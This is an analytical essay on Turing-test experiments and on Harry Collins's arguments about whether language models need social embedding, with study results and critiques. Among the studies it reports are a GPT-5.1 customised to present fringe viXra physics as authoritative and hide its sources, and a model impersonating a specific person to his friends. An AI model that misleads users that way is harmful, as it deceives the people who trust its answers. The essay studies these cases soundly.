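| Known or supposed abilities and limits of language models | 24 | 0.29 |
| Access to the physical world through the body and senses | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |

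Judges who relied on language were wrong more often than right. They mentioned colloquial Finnish in 23 verdicts, and every time they took it as a sign of a human. Of these verdicts, 2 were correct, 15 were wrong and 6 were undecided.

In one game, the judge asked what advice the players would give to their ten-year-old selves. One player advised worrying less about other people's opinions and enjoying even slightly embarrassing hobbies. The other recommended taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18. The judge chose the first player because of a missing comma and the spoken form *mee*, roughly like "gonna" in English. Segersven and Henttonen use this exchange to illustrate how judges went wrong, since the judge favoured the more casual spelling over the more specific and personal advice.

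In sociological imitation games with human imitators, language has consistently been the best clue. An outsider may know the facts about a group but still phrase things as no member would. ChatGPT 5.2 could write spoken Finnish, and its prompt told it to be casual, whereas people who apply this experience to machines will expect a language model to write stiff, formal Finnish. The human players were taking part in a university study, and some may have written more carefully than they would to a friend. If so, a judge could have identified the machine by looking for the less formal player.

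The judges did slightly better when they used other clues. Without the 58 verdicts based on language, the ratio for the remaining 120 is about 0.13. The researchers report a statistically significant advantage for questions about the self, but they compared those verdicts with all the others, more than half of which were based on language. The other three kinds of reason together also have a ratio of about 0.13, so questions about the self look good mainly because the verdicts based on language were so poor.

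Judges who relied on what they knew about language models had the highest ratio, 0.29, but this was only a trend (p = 0.059). The result fits Jones and Bergen's finding that judges did well when they typed nonsense or tried to make the model drop its instructions. Even if the advantage is real, someone from any country could try the same tricks, so it doesn't come from being Finnish.

The classification was also uncertain. The two researchers initially disagreed about 69 of the 178 verdicts, or 39%, and settled these by discussion. A judge's reason often fits several categories. For example, a remark about a childhood memory may concern both what the player remembered and how they worded it.

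### Knowing what machines can do

Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the outcome of a Turing test depends partly on the judges' AI literacy, their understanding of what AI systems can and cannot do. The other factors they identify are the model's competence in the field, its prompt, and how many signs of membership the human players share. A judge who speaks perfect Finnish may still mistake the machine for a human if they assume that machines can't speak it that well.

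The mistakes about colloquial Finnish support this idea, but the study could not test it directly. Of the people who registered, 83% said they used language models at least once a month. The researchers did not link these answers to the games, so they could not check whether frequent users judged better.

Jones and Bergen found that people who knew more about language models were not consistently better judges. This fits the Finnish result, because general familiarity may not include the particular fact a judge needs. Someone who uses a chatbot every day to draft formal letters may never have seen it write slang. Researchers could tell half of the judges beforehand that the model writes convincing spoken Finnish. If those judges were more accurate than the rest, the mistaken belief would explain much of the model's success.

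### Bodies in Helsinki and on the cliff

Questions that depended on the body and the senses gave Finnish judges no advantage, but this result conflicts only weakly with the climbing pilot because it rests on just 14 verdicts. A rough calculation puts the true ratio for such questions anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5, so judges could have been right three-quarters of the time without the study showing it.

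The two studies also classify questions differently. In the Finnish classification, a question about fear or sticking to a training routine would probably count as one about the self, because that category includes feelings and routines. The climbers' most useful questions may therefore fall into a category where Finnish judges had a small positive ratio. ChatGPT 5.2 was also a much newer model, with a prompt designed to keep it from sounding like an assistant.

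The judges' knowledge may matter as well. A judge who asks a stranger what is outside the window can't look, so any plausible answer will do. But a climber who asks how it feels to be tired halfway up a long route has probably felt it and can compare the answer with experience. Questions about the body should work best when the judge has had the experience and knows which details people who haven't had it get wrong. Neither study varied the judges' knowledge, but an experimenter could show climbers and non-climbers the same questions and answers and see which group judged better.

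### Classmates

*GIFT-AI* (Geoghegan, 2026) describes a classroom exercise at the University of Gothenburg in which students usually identified the machine quickly. Geoghegan ran it with about fifty master's students in communications, who worked in groups of three to six. Some students asked questions, another relayed the questions and answers, and a human player sat outside the room. The machine was ChatGPT-4o, which Geoghegan had given a neutral, friendly, apathetic or devious persona. The devious persona was meant to seem like a person pretending to be an AI system.

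The model's answers sometimes gave it away because they were too detailed. Asked about the weather in Colombia, the student answered that it was about 12 degrees and a bit sunny, while the model gave separate reports for Bogotá, the Caribbean coast and Medellín. Its answers could also be too honest. When a judge asked what to tell a landlord after accidentally poisoning the landlord's cat, the student suggested saying that the cat had got out and would surely come back, while the model recommended telling the truth.

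The students found the model's slang especially bad. They called it "cringe" and pointed to abbreviations such as "probs" and "idk" ("I don't know"). In Finland, casual language had made the machine seem human. But the Gothenburg students knew one another and had their own group chat, where they would have seen how their classmates wrote. About two-thirds of the class came from outside Sweden, and many were using English as a second language. Slang that would suit an American teenager may have sounded wrong in that group. ChatGPT-4o was also an older model, and Jones and Bergen's judges had usually spotted it too.

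This exercise is weak evidence about how often the model could pass. Geoghegan gives no counts, and he designed the exercise to start discussions about language, not to measure a success rate. Many judges knew which classmate was outside the room, so they could look for that person's way of writing. Some of the students' explanations may also have been hindsight. In an exchange about being in a dark room, both the student and the model called the experience "weird" and added "I guess", yet the class found only the model's answer stilted.

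The model fooled judges only when the human player deliberately wrote like an AI system. Turing assumed that the human player would help the judge. A player who would rather play a joke can make the machine pass even if the machine hasn't improved, so experimenters need to give the human player a reason to want to be recognised as human.

### One particular man

In their Personal Imitation Game, Wellyanto and colleagues had a machine imitate the lead author of their paper in front of people who had known him for 2 to 13 years. Each round lasted up to ten minutes.

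In the first 30 rounds, played among groups of friends without a machine, the judge identified the right person in 17 (57%), which is not significantly better than guessing. This makes the later results hard to interpret, because if people can't reliably tell one friend from another under these rules, a machine could do as well without imitating a friend very closely.

The machine was built around Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Its prompt included a personality profile, a description of the man's writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. For each reply, the machine also searched an archive of about 434,000 messages from his conversations and added the 50 most relevant pieces to the prompt. It waited before answering and displayed its replies at a human typing speed.

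| Players | Rounds | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system against a friend, both imitating the man | 10 | Judges chose the system in 7 (70%) | 40% to 89% |
| The man against the system | 20 | Judges chose the man in 13 (65%) | 43% to 82% |

Neither result differs significantly from chance. The system may be more convincing as the man than his friends are, and less convincing than the man himself, but the intervals are too wide to show either. The man was also at a disadvantage in the second set of games because he had to answer two chats at once.

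The judges didn't know that a machine was taking part. When the researchers asked afterwards whether any player might have been an AI system, 6 of the 20 judges said they had suspected it. People who expect a friend to be imitating another friend will look for small differences in personality rather than signs of a machine, so the game resembles an undetected fraud more than a Turing test.

Some judges noticed that the system overdid the man's habits, using too many emojis and repeating the greeting "Yo bruh" three times in the same format. It also copied his phrases better than his timing. One friend said that it used a favourite expression at the beginning of the conversation that the man usually saved for the end. Another called it incompetent and became suspicious when it didn't argue.

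The system also missed a chance to use a shared memory. In one game, the judge recognised the man when he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party together. The system had access to the same exchange but did not take up the subject.

The Individual Turing Test, another experiment cited by Wellyanto and colleagues, shows more directly how much the judge's knowledge matters. Its organisers also used ten years of a volunteer's private messages and had judges rank possible replies by how likely the volunteer was to have written them. The imitations failed with judges who knew the volunteer but did much better with strangers.

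### What members can still ask

The most promising question a friend can ask is about something that only the two friends know. A machine with no access to their history could only guess or avoid the question. The Personal Imitation Game barred direct questions of this kind, so its results don't show how the system would have handled them.

Even this advantage depends on what the machine can read. OpenAI released a plugin in August 2026 that lets ChatGPT search a user's Apple Messages. A question about a birthday present is a poor test if the machine can find a text thanking the giver. Friends would have to ask about things they had never written down but remembered well enough to recognise a wrong answer.

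Members of larger communities also know things they seldom write about. Climbers' questions about fear may have worked for this reason, or because the machine had no body. The evidence that such questions expose a machine comes from one pilot study with an old model, so it is suggestive at best. Technical vocabulary and facts about a field are poor clues, since even that model handled them well. Slang can still help a judge who knows exactly how a small group writes, but a judge who treats casual language as a sign of a human is likely to mistake the machine for the human.

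## Whether fluency requires membership of a society

Climbers and old friends may still detect a machine because they know things they have seldom written down. Collins has argued since 1990 that people acquire such knowledge by living in a society, and that computers fail to talk as people do because nobody has brought them up in one. Dreyfus instead attributed the failure to computers' lack of a body.

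Collins thinks most knowledge belongs to groups, and that an individual brain mainly draws on what its group knows. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, compares people to thermometers, because a person's fluency depends on the society around them as a thermometer's reading depends on the liquid around it. In an interview with Justin Richards for BCS, a British professional body for computing, he said artificial intelligence is "not about building a brain, it's about building a society". He also used the example of a cricket bat. People recognise one because they live among people who have cricket bats, and someone with an equally good brain in a society without them would have nothing to recognise.

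### Salutes and greetings

In a 1998 book, Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch distinguished mimeomorphic actions from polimorphic ones. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, illustrate the distinction with a salute and a greeting. A salute is mimeomorphic because a soldier can make the same movement every time, and anyone who copies the movement has saluted. A greeting is polimorphic because its form has to change with the setting. If someone greets a colleague with "Good morning!" and repeats it in the same tone each time they pass in the corridor that day, she will think he is joking, hostile or unwell.

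A machine can copy a salute, but to greet people properly it would have to know what counts as a greeting in that place, at that time and between those two people. Programmers can't list every situation in advance, because societies keep changing and people often break their own rules in ways that others accept. Collins therefore thought that only someone who had learned a group's ways by taking part in its life, a process called socialisation, could manage polimorphic actions such as greeting.

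He also thought that people overlook this gap because they fill it themselves. Collins (2021), in *The science of artificial intelligence and its critics*, describes using a calculator to convert his height of 69 inches into centimetres. It shows 175.26, which is far too precise for a person whose height changes with each breath. He reads it as 175 without noticing the correction. Collins calls this repair. People also repair each other's mumbled or half-finished sentences, but a calculator can't repair a badly typed sum.

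This was a strong objection to programs that followed hand-written rules. It is weaker against language models, which change their wording to suit the conversation and can usually make sense of misspelt messages. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues that these models can have tacit knowledge in the philosopher Martin Davies's sense, meaning rules that affect a system's behaviour although nobody has written them into it. Collins's idea of a group's knowledge is more demanding, since it includes knowing when members would accept a broken rule. Judges can test whether a model varies its greetings as a member would.

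### The claims of 2018

In his book *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018), quoted in Conversational Leadership's *against humanitys surrender to computers*, Collins wrote that a computer would have to be fully embedded in ordinary human society before it could speak a language fluently, pass a severe Turing test and match human intelligence in full. He also wrote that engineers would not achieve this embedding by gradually improving existing techniques.

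In *Turing Test*, an article for The Conversation, Collins says that in a severe test the judge and the human player must share a culture, and the machine must imitate someone from that culture. The test should last longer than five minutes and, because it is about understanding text, the standard should be the best few per cent of copy-editors. Judges should also use Winograd schemas, pairs of sentences in which changing a word changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy won't fit in the suitcase because it is too small", "it" is the suitcase, but if "small" is replaced with "large", "it" is the trophy. In his 2021 article Collins added that a demanding test should check whether the machine can repair broken speech as people do.

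Collins took his evidence from the translation programs of the time. Google Translate turned both trophy sentences into French with the same pronoun, although *valise* (suitcase) is feminine and needs a different one. *Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020), a review of the book, repeats another of its examples. Collins had the program translate "I field at short leg", an expression from cricket, into other languages and back. It came back unchanged from Hindi and Afrikaans, which people speak in cricketing countries, but French turned it into "I plant with short leg".

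Every program in a 2016 contest did badly on Winograd schemas, but by 2020 machines were getting about 90% right, as the computer scientist Ernest Davis told Collins. Collins replied that this made no difference to his argument, because machines still failed on many other simple problems and people scored close to 100%. He had a point, since he had always said that engineers could fix any particular example once someone had published it. But he had also recommended these schemas as the basis for a serious test, and machines nearly matched people on them within a few years.

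None of the later tests on language models meets all his conditions. Jones and Bergen's judges were students and paid volunteers, and most of them made small talk. Few checked for repair, though the ones who typed nonsense were among the most successful. The Finnish test came closer, because the judges and human players shared a culture and had unlimited time, but it had only 36 games and did not select judges for their skill. So nobody has yet refuted the claim that passing a severe test requires embedding in a society.

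Collins's claim that a computer must be fully embedded in society to become fluent has held up less well. By 2024 he was writing of "startling improvements in language handling", while insisting that language models had not had a human upbringing. If these models are fluent, his claim is false. Collins could say that real fluency means being able to pass a severe test, but then his claim about fluency would only repeat his claim about the test.

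It is also unclear what would count as embedding. If a model passed a severe test next year, a defender could say that its training must have embedded it in society. To rule this out, Collins would need to say beforehand how to tell whether a machine is embedded without looking at its test results. His claim about current techniques has a similar problem. Language models are neural networks, like the systems he criticised in 2018, but people can disagree about whether the progress since then has been incremental. In 2021 he allowed that much larger networks might succeed, though "maybe not".

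Baum doubted that embedding in a society was necessary. In a survey he had run about ten years earlier, most experts on general-purpose AI thought that a text or voice connection would probably be enough. This was only their opinion, but they were right that text could take machines a long way. Timms (2018), in *Computer says*, another review of the book, objects that Collins uses sociology alone and ignores how evolution, motivation and learning mechanisms produce intelligent behaviour. The objection is fair, since an account of where people get their knowledge doesn't rule out other ways of getting it.

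### A childhood the models never had

In 2024 Collins revised his objection. He now thinks language models come closer to socialisation than any earlier programs, because they learn from what people write rather than from rules that programmers have extracted. He treats their success as support for the sociology of knowledge. But he also thinks they begin their education too late.

Children learn to speak and acquire their first moral concepts at home. They learn to read and write at school, and some later learn a specialist language at work or university. A language model has only written material, so by Collins's reckoning it starts most of the way through school and misses the family altogether. He argues that this is why models have no moral understanding:

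1. Parents call a rattle a rattle every time, and from this consistency a baby learns that the world is stable and that some descriptions are true.
2. A sense of truth is the first building block of morality.
3. A language model reads every opinion on the internet at once, with no trusted adults to narrow the choice.
4. So it never learns the difference between true and false, and has nothing on which to build a moral sense.

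Collins says that the part about babies is speculation. His evidence about models is that they make things up. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it listed six books as his. One had the wrong date and a mistake in the title, one didn't seem to exist, and two were altered versions of other people's books.

To show that a lack of consciousness isn't the explanation, Collins imagines a baby who can read from birth and whose only contact with the world is the whole internet. Collins thinks this baby, though conscious, would form no stable picture of the world either.

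The weakest step in Collins's argument is from truth to morality. A child who has learned that the rattle is called a rattle can use this knowledge to lie about who broke it. Collins distinguishes getting the facts right from being determined to tell others the truth, and naming rattles teaches only how to get the facts right. Children may also learn that determination at home, but they would have to learn it from being trusted, caught and forgiven, and his argument leaves those experiences out.

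Step 3 also requires writing to be less stable than it is. Writers disagree about politics but hardly ever about which animal is a dog, and this consistency is partly why a model can learn the language. Writers may be similarly consistent about basic morals. Collins notes that OpenAI used workers in Kenya to label toxic text for a product that people in Western countries would use, and infers that many societies share basic moral categories. If so, most of what these societies write should also reflect those categories.

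A simpler explanation for the invented books is that a model that learns to produce likely text will produce a likely title when it has too little information to produce the right one. This explains why it does worse on questions about a sociologist's publications than on questions about the highest mountain in the world. People raised in loving families also misremember book titles, though they are usually better at admitting that they don't know.

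An anonymous referee told Collins that a newer version of ChatGPT no longer made the mistake. Collins replied that engineers might have added a check against lists of books without fixing the underlying tendency, and he cited a newspaper report that models were still producing gibberish. If someone had found a deeper solution, he added, he would want to know how it worked, and his paper would have been useful for pointing to the right problem. This reply reasonably defends the paper, but it does not support the claim that only an upbringing could solve the problem.

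Companies do give their models moral training later on, by having people rank a model's answers and then training it to give more of the kind they prefer. Collins calls this retrospective socialisation, with the company's staff acting as surrogate parents. He doubts it can replace a childhood, since an adult who learns from correction already knows what truth is. Once a machine can recognise speech and objects well enough, he would rather see it grow up in a family, as researchers tried with chimpanzees.

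Collins infers that models lack moral understanding from how they learned, but he and Evans say to judge a person's grasp of a practice by whether members can catch them out in conversation. To test models the same way, judges would put moral problems to a model and to people, and Segersven's planned games with vegans would be a start. One small example suggests that the result might be surprising. In the Gothenburg classroom, the model advised telling a landlord the truth about his poisoned cat, while the student, who presumably had the childhood the model lacked, suggested a lie. Such a game would test only moral talk. A person can give good advice about honesty and still cheat on his taxes, and a model's conduct might also differ from its advice.

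### Eight reasons to ignore a paper

Collins's work with Simon Thorne, a computer scientist, turns from children to trained scientists. Scientists receive far more papers than they can read, so they have to know which ones to ignore. In a study published in 2014, Collins sent a small group of gravitational wave physicists a paper in which a physics professor attacked the standard detectors, which send laser light through a vacuum. All of the physicists decided not to pursue it, although one praised its text, equations and figures and said that its author knew how to write a scientific paper.

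Collins and Thorne list eight grounds for this decision. The physicists gave seven, and Collins added the eighth, about training, based on his own understanding of how science works. The right-hand column covers whether an outsider with a good library could find out the same thing.

| Ground for ignoring the paper | Could an outsider find out from written sources? |
|---|---|
| Training had taught the physicists to look elsewhere | Hardly |
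| The style was subtly wrong | Perhaps, by comparing many papers |
| They had never heard of the journal | Roughly, from how often others cite it |
| They had never heard of the author | Roughly, from citations |
| They had never come across this paper or anything like it by him | Roughly, from citations |
| The author had achieved little in science | Yes, from his publications |
| The journal's authors kept citing one another | Yes, though nobody has fixed how much is too much |
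| It was a typical crank attack on relativity, and such attacks are long out of date | Yes, from the literature on relativity |

Collins and Thorne argue that these judgements are almost entirely tacit, and that physicists acquire them by talking in small groups to which no language model belongs. But they inferred their conclusion about models from a survey of physicists, and did not give the paper to any model. The table suggests that their conclusion is too strong. A model with access to citation records could probably discover that hardly anyone had heard of the journal.

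They concede that a model might "stumble on" similar criteria by reading. They reply that physicists would not accept a statistical measure in place of their own sense of relevance, because it would exclude every new idea at the start. But the physicists' own criterion, "never heard of the author", would exclude most newcomers too, and the physicists knew it. One mentioned the risk of "missing an unknown Einstein". The physicists have an advantage when an unusual idea comes from someone they respect. When Joseph Weber claimed that his detectors were far more sensitive than others believed, physicists considered the claim because of who he was. A newcomer could learn how much Weber's colleagues respected him only from them or from someone, like Collins, who had written it down.

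### A goat after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne tested models on a version of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a car is in one of three boxes and goats are in the other two. The contestant picks box A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to reveal a goat and offers a switch to box B. The contestant should switch, because A still has a one-in-three chance of holding the car, which leaves two in three for B.

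In 2023 Colin Fraser asked ChatGPT the same question but said that the doors were made of glass. It still recommended switching, although anyone could see where the car was. Later versions got this right. Collins and Thorne suggest that either the models had learned from people discussing Fraser's puzzle online or the company had corrected the answer by hand. They say that in both cases the people had become cleverer, not the model.

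Collins and Thorne wanted a puzzle that nobody had discussed, so they set the Monty Hall problem after an apocalypse and changed nothing else. In April 2025 they gave it to 20 models, which all advised the contestant to switch. Seven mentioned the apocalypse, but none considered that a survivor might prefer the goat. Fourteen people answered the same question. Collins and Thorne discarded four of their answers, two because they gave no explanation and two because they focused on disputing the original solution. The other ten people all noted that a goat might now be worth more than a car. Someone who wants a goat should stay with box A, which has a two-in-three chance of holding one.

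Discarding the four replies doesn't explain the contrast, since 10 out of 14 is still very different from none out of 20. The instructions may explain some of it. Collins and Thorne explained the original problem and its solution to the people just before asking the new question, so it was clear that the apocalypse had been added for a reason. The models seem to have received only the question, which would have made the twist less obvious. Their answer was also correct for a contestant who wanted the car, as some of the people pointed out.

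Other examples suggest that models of that generation did repeat familiar answers when the question had changed. Nikhil Anand told GPT-4o that someone had put a dead cat in a box with a radioactive isotope, and asked how likely the cat was to be alive the next day. It answered 50%, as if this were the physicist Erwin Schrödinger's puzzle, in which the cat starts out alive. Collins and Thorne call this overshadowing, because the many texts about the standard version hide the detail that matters.

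Collins and Thorne conclude that models seem cleverer over time because human writing improves, and that "the intelligence is in the humans". They do not deny that better design and training can also help. But one of their own observations is hard to fit into this explanation. Collins tried a version of Monty Hall in which the doors were opaque but the goats defecated on the way into their boxes, and ChatGPT handled it perfectly. It seems unlikely that anyone had discussed this version online, and they admit that how the model did it "remains a puzzle".

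They predict that models will solve the apocalypse puzzle within a year or two of publication because people will have written about it. This doesn't settle the matter either, since someone who thinks models are getting better at reasoning would also expect them to solve it by then. Researchers could distinguish the two views by regularly writing new puzzles and giving each set, while still unpublished, to older and newer models. If the newer models did much better, human discussion of those puzzles could not be the reason.

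### Models told to trust the fringe

In April 2026 Collins returned to fringe physics, this time with actual models. For *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) made two customised versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.1, one about gravitational waves and the other about the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism. Two physicists chose ten papers on each subject from viXra, a website for unorthodox work. The team uploaded the papers and instructed the models to treat them as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream science, and not to give references that would lead back to viXra.

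The physicists asked 11 questions and marked the answers out of ten, giving the ordinary model between 6 and 10 and the customised ones between 0 and 2. For example, when asked whether the fine-structure constant follows from the best way to pack spheres, a customised model said yes, but the physicists say there is no known connection. The authors who were not physicists could not have told the good answers from the bad ones without help.

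This is a useful warning, because each customised model sounded like an expert after about ten hours spent choosing its papers and a few more setting it up. But it doesn't show that models can't recognise fringe science. The customised models followed their instructions, much as an actor could recite crank physics without believing it, and the ordinary model, with the same parameters, gave mainstream answers.

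Collins and colleagues describe another test that bears more directly on judgement. They told a panel of models that LIGO had detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses spiralling together with a neutron star of 10 solar masses, and asked them to write a paper announcing the discovery. A neutron star can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, but only one or two models noticed the error. None noticed that a system with such a heavy black hole would produce waves too low in frequency for LIGO to detect. Collins, who is not a physicist, wrote the question, which shows how much he had learned from physicists. The models may have missed the errors because the request to write a paper led them to take the discovery for granted. Their lack of access to physicists' conversations doesn't explain why they missed the frequency problem, since LIGO's frequency range is public.

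### Mathematics done in writing

Collins and Thorne say that language models have reached PhD level in searching the literature "but not at the original thought element". Their paper was accepted in February 2026, and the mathematics of that autumn has made this claim out of date.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that within a day the company withdrew three of them because of errors.

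The problems were unsolved, so the model could not have found the answers by searching a library. It used ideas from human mathematicians, but so does every mathematician, and people do not credit the intelligence in a new proof only to those who wrote the textbooks.

Collins and Thorne accept that machines could make some discoveries in what they call hypernormal science, where researchers agree so completely about methods and assumptions that progress consists of solving set puzzles and is limited only by time and resources. Their example is molecular biology. They say that if computers add to knowledge in a field, it must be close to hypernormal. Mathematics is like such a field in that mathematicians nearly always agree on whether a proof is correct, but finding the proof takes creativity, which hypernormal fields are supposed not to need. If a field counts as hypernormal whenever a machine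 succeeds in it, no discovery by a machine could count against their view.

Mathematics, unlike climbing, is practised in writing. A climber can describe a route without being able to climb it, but someone who writes down a correct new proof has done mathematics. A typed conversation can therefore test contributory expertise in mathematics, which is the ability to carry out the practice and add to it. OpenAI's model has this expertise and acquired it without the apprenticeship among practitioners that Collins and Evans describe, so contributory expertise doesn't always require membership of the group.

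Collins passed as a gravitational wave physicist without being able to do the physicists' calculations, whereas the model can do advanced mathematics but has never sat in on a meeting where mathematicians discussed which results excited them. It worked on problems that people had already posed. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion". Even when a proof is correct, people still have to work out why it works, what else it leads to and whether it matters.

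### Talk that nobody records

Collins's objection holds up best when it concerns what experts tell each other before anyone writes it down. One of his examples is the TEA laser, an early type of carbon dioxide laser. Scientists who tried to build one from published circuit diagrams naturally put its heavy capacitor, about the size of a car battery, on the bench. The laser didn't work because the wire from the capacitor to the top electrode was too long. A group with a working laser had mounted the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the electrode, which kept the wire short. People who spent time with that group copied the arrangement, often without knowing why it mattered. The explanation, that a long wire has too much inductance, became widely known only later.

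Reading could not have revealed the trick before someone wrote about it. Each new line of research produces more unwritten knowledge of this kind, so people and machines that learn only by reading are always somewhat behind. For example, a model that has read every paper on gravitational waves may not know which new result the specialists privately distrust. It could guess from their publications, but it would be most likely to guess wrong about the newest work, where there is least to read.

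This objection is smaller than the one Collins made in 2018, because it concerns access. Collins and Thorne imagine placing a language model among gravitational wave physicists to learn from their conversations, as Collins did for 45 years. They think it would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics, but they say Collins lacks one too. They also worry about letting models learn from speech in general. A scientific group controls who takes part in its discussions, but a model that listened to everybody would pick up a lot of nonsense that its makers would struggle to correct.

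A model that listened to one group's meetings would avoid that problem, and it might soon learn which results the members distrusted. But it might still have missed the upside-down capacitor, which nobody needed to mention because visitors to the laboratory could see how the group had mounted it.
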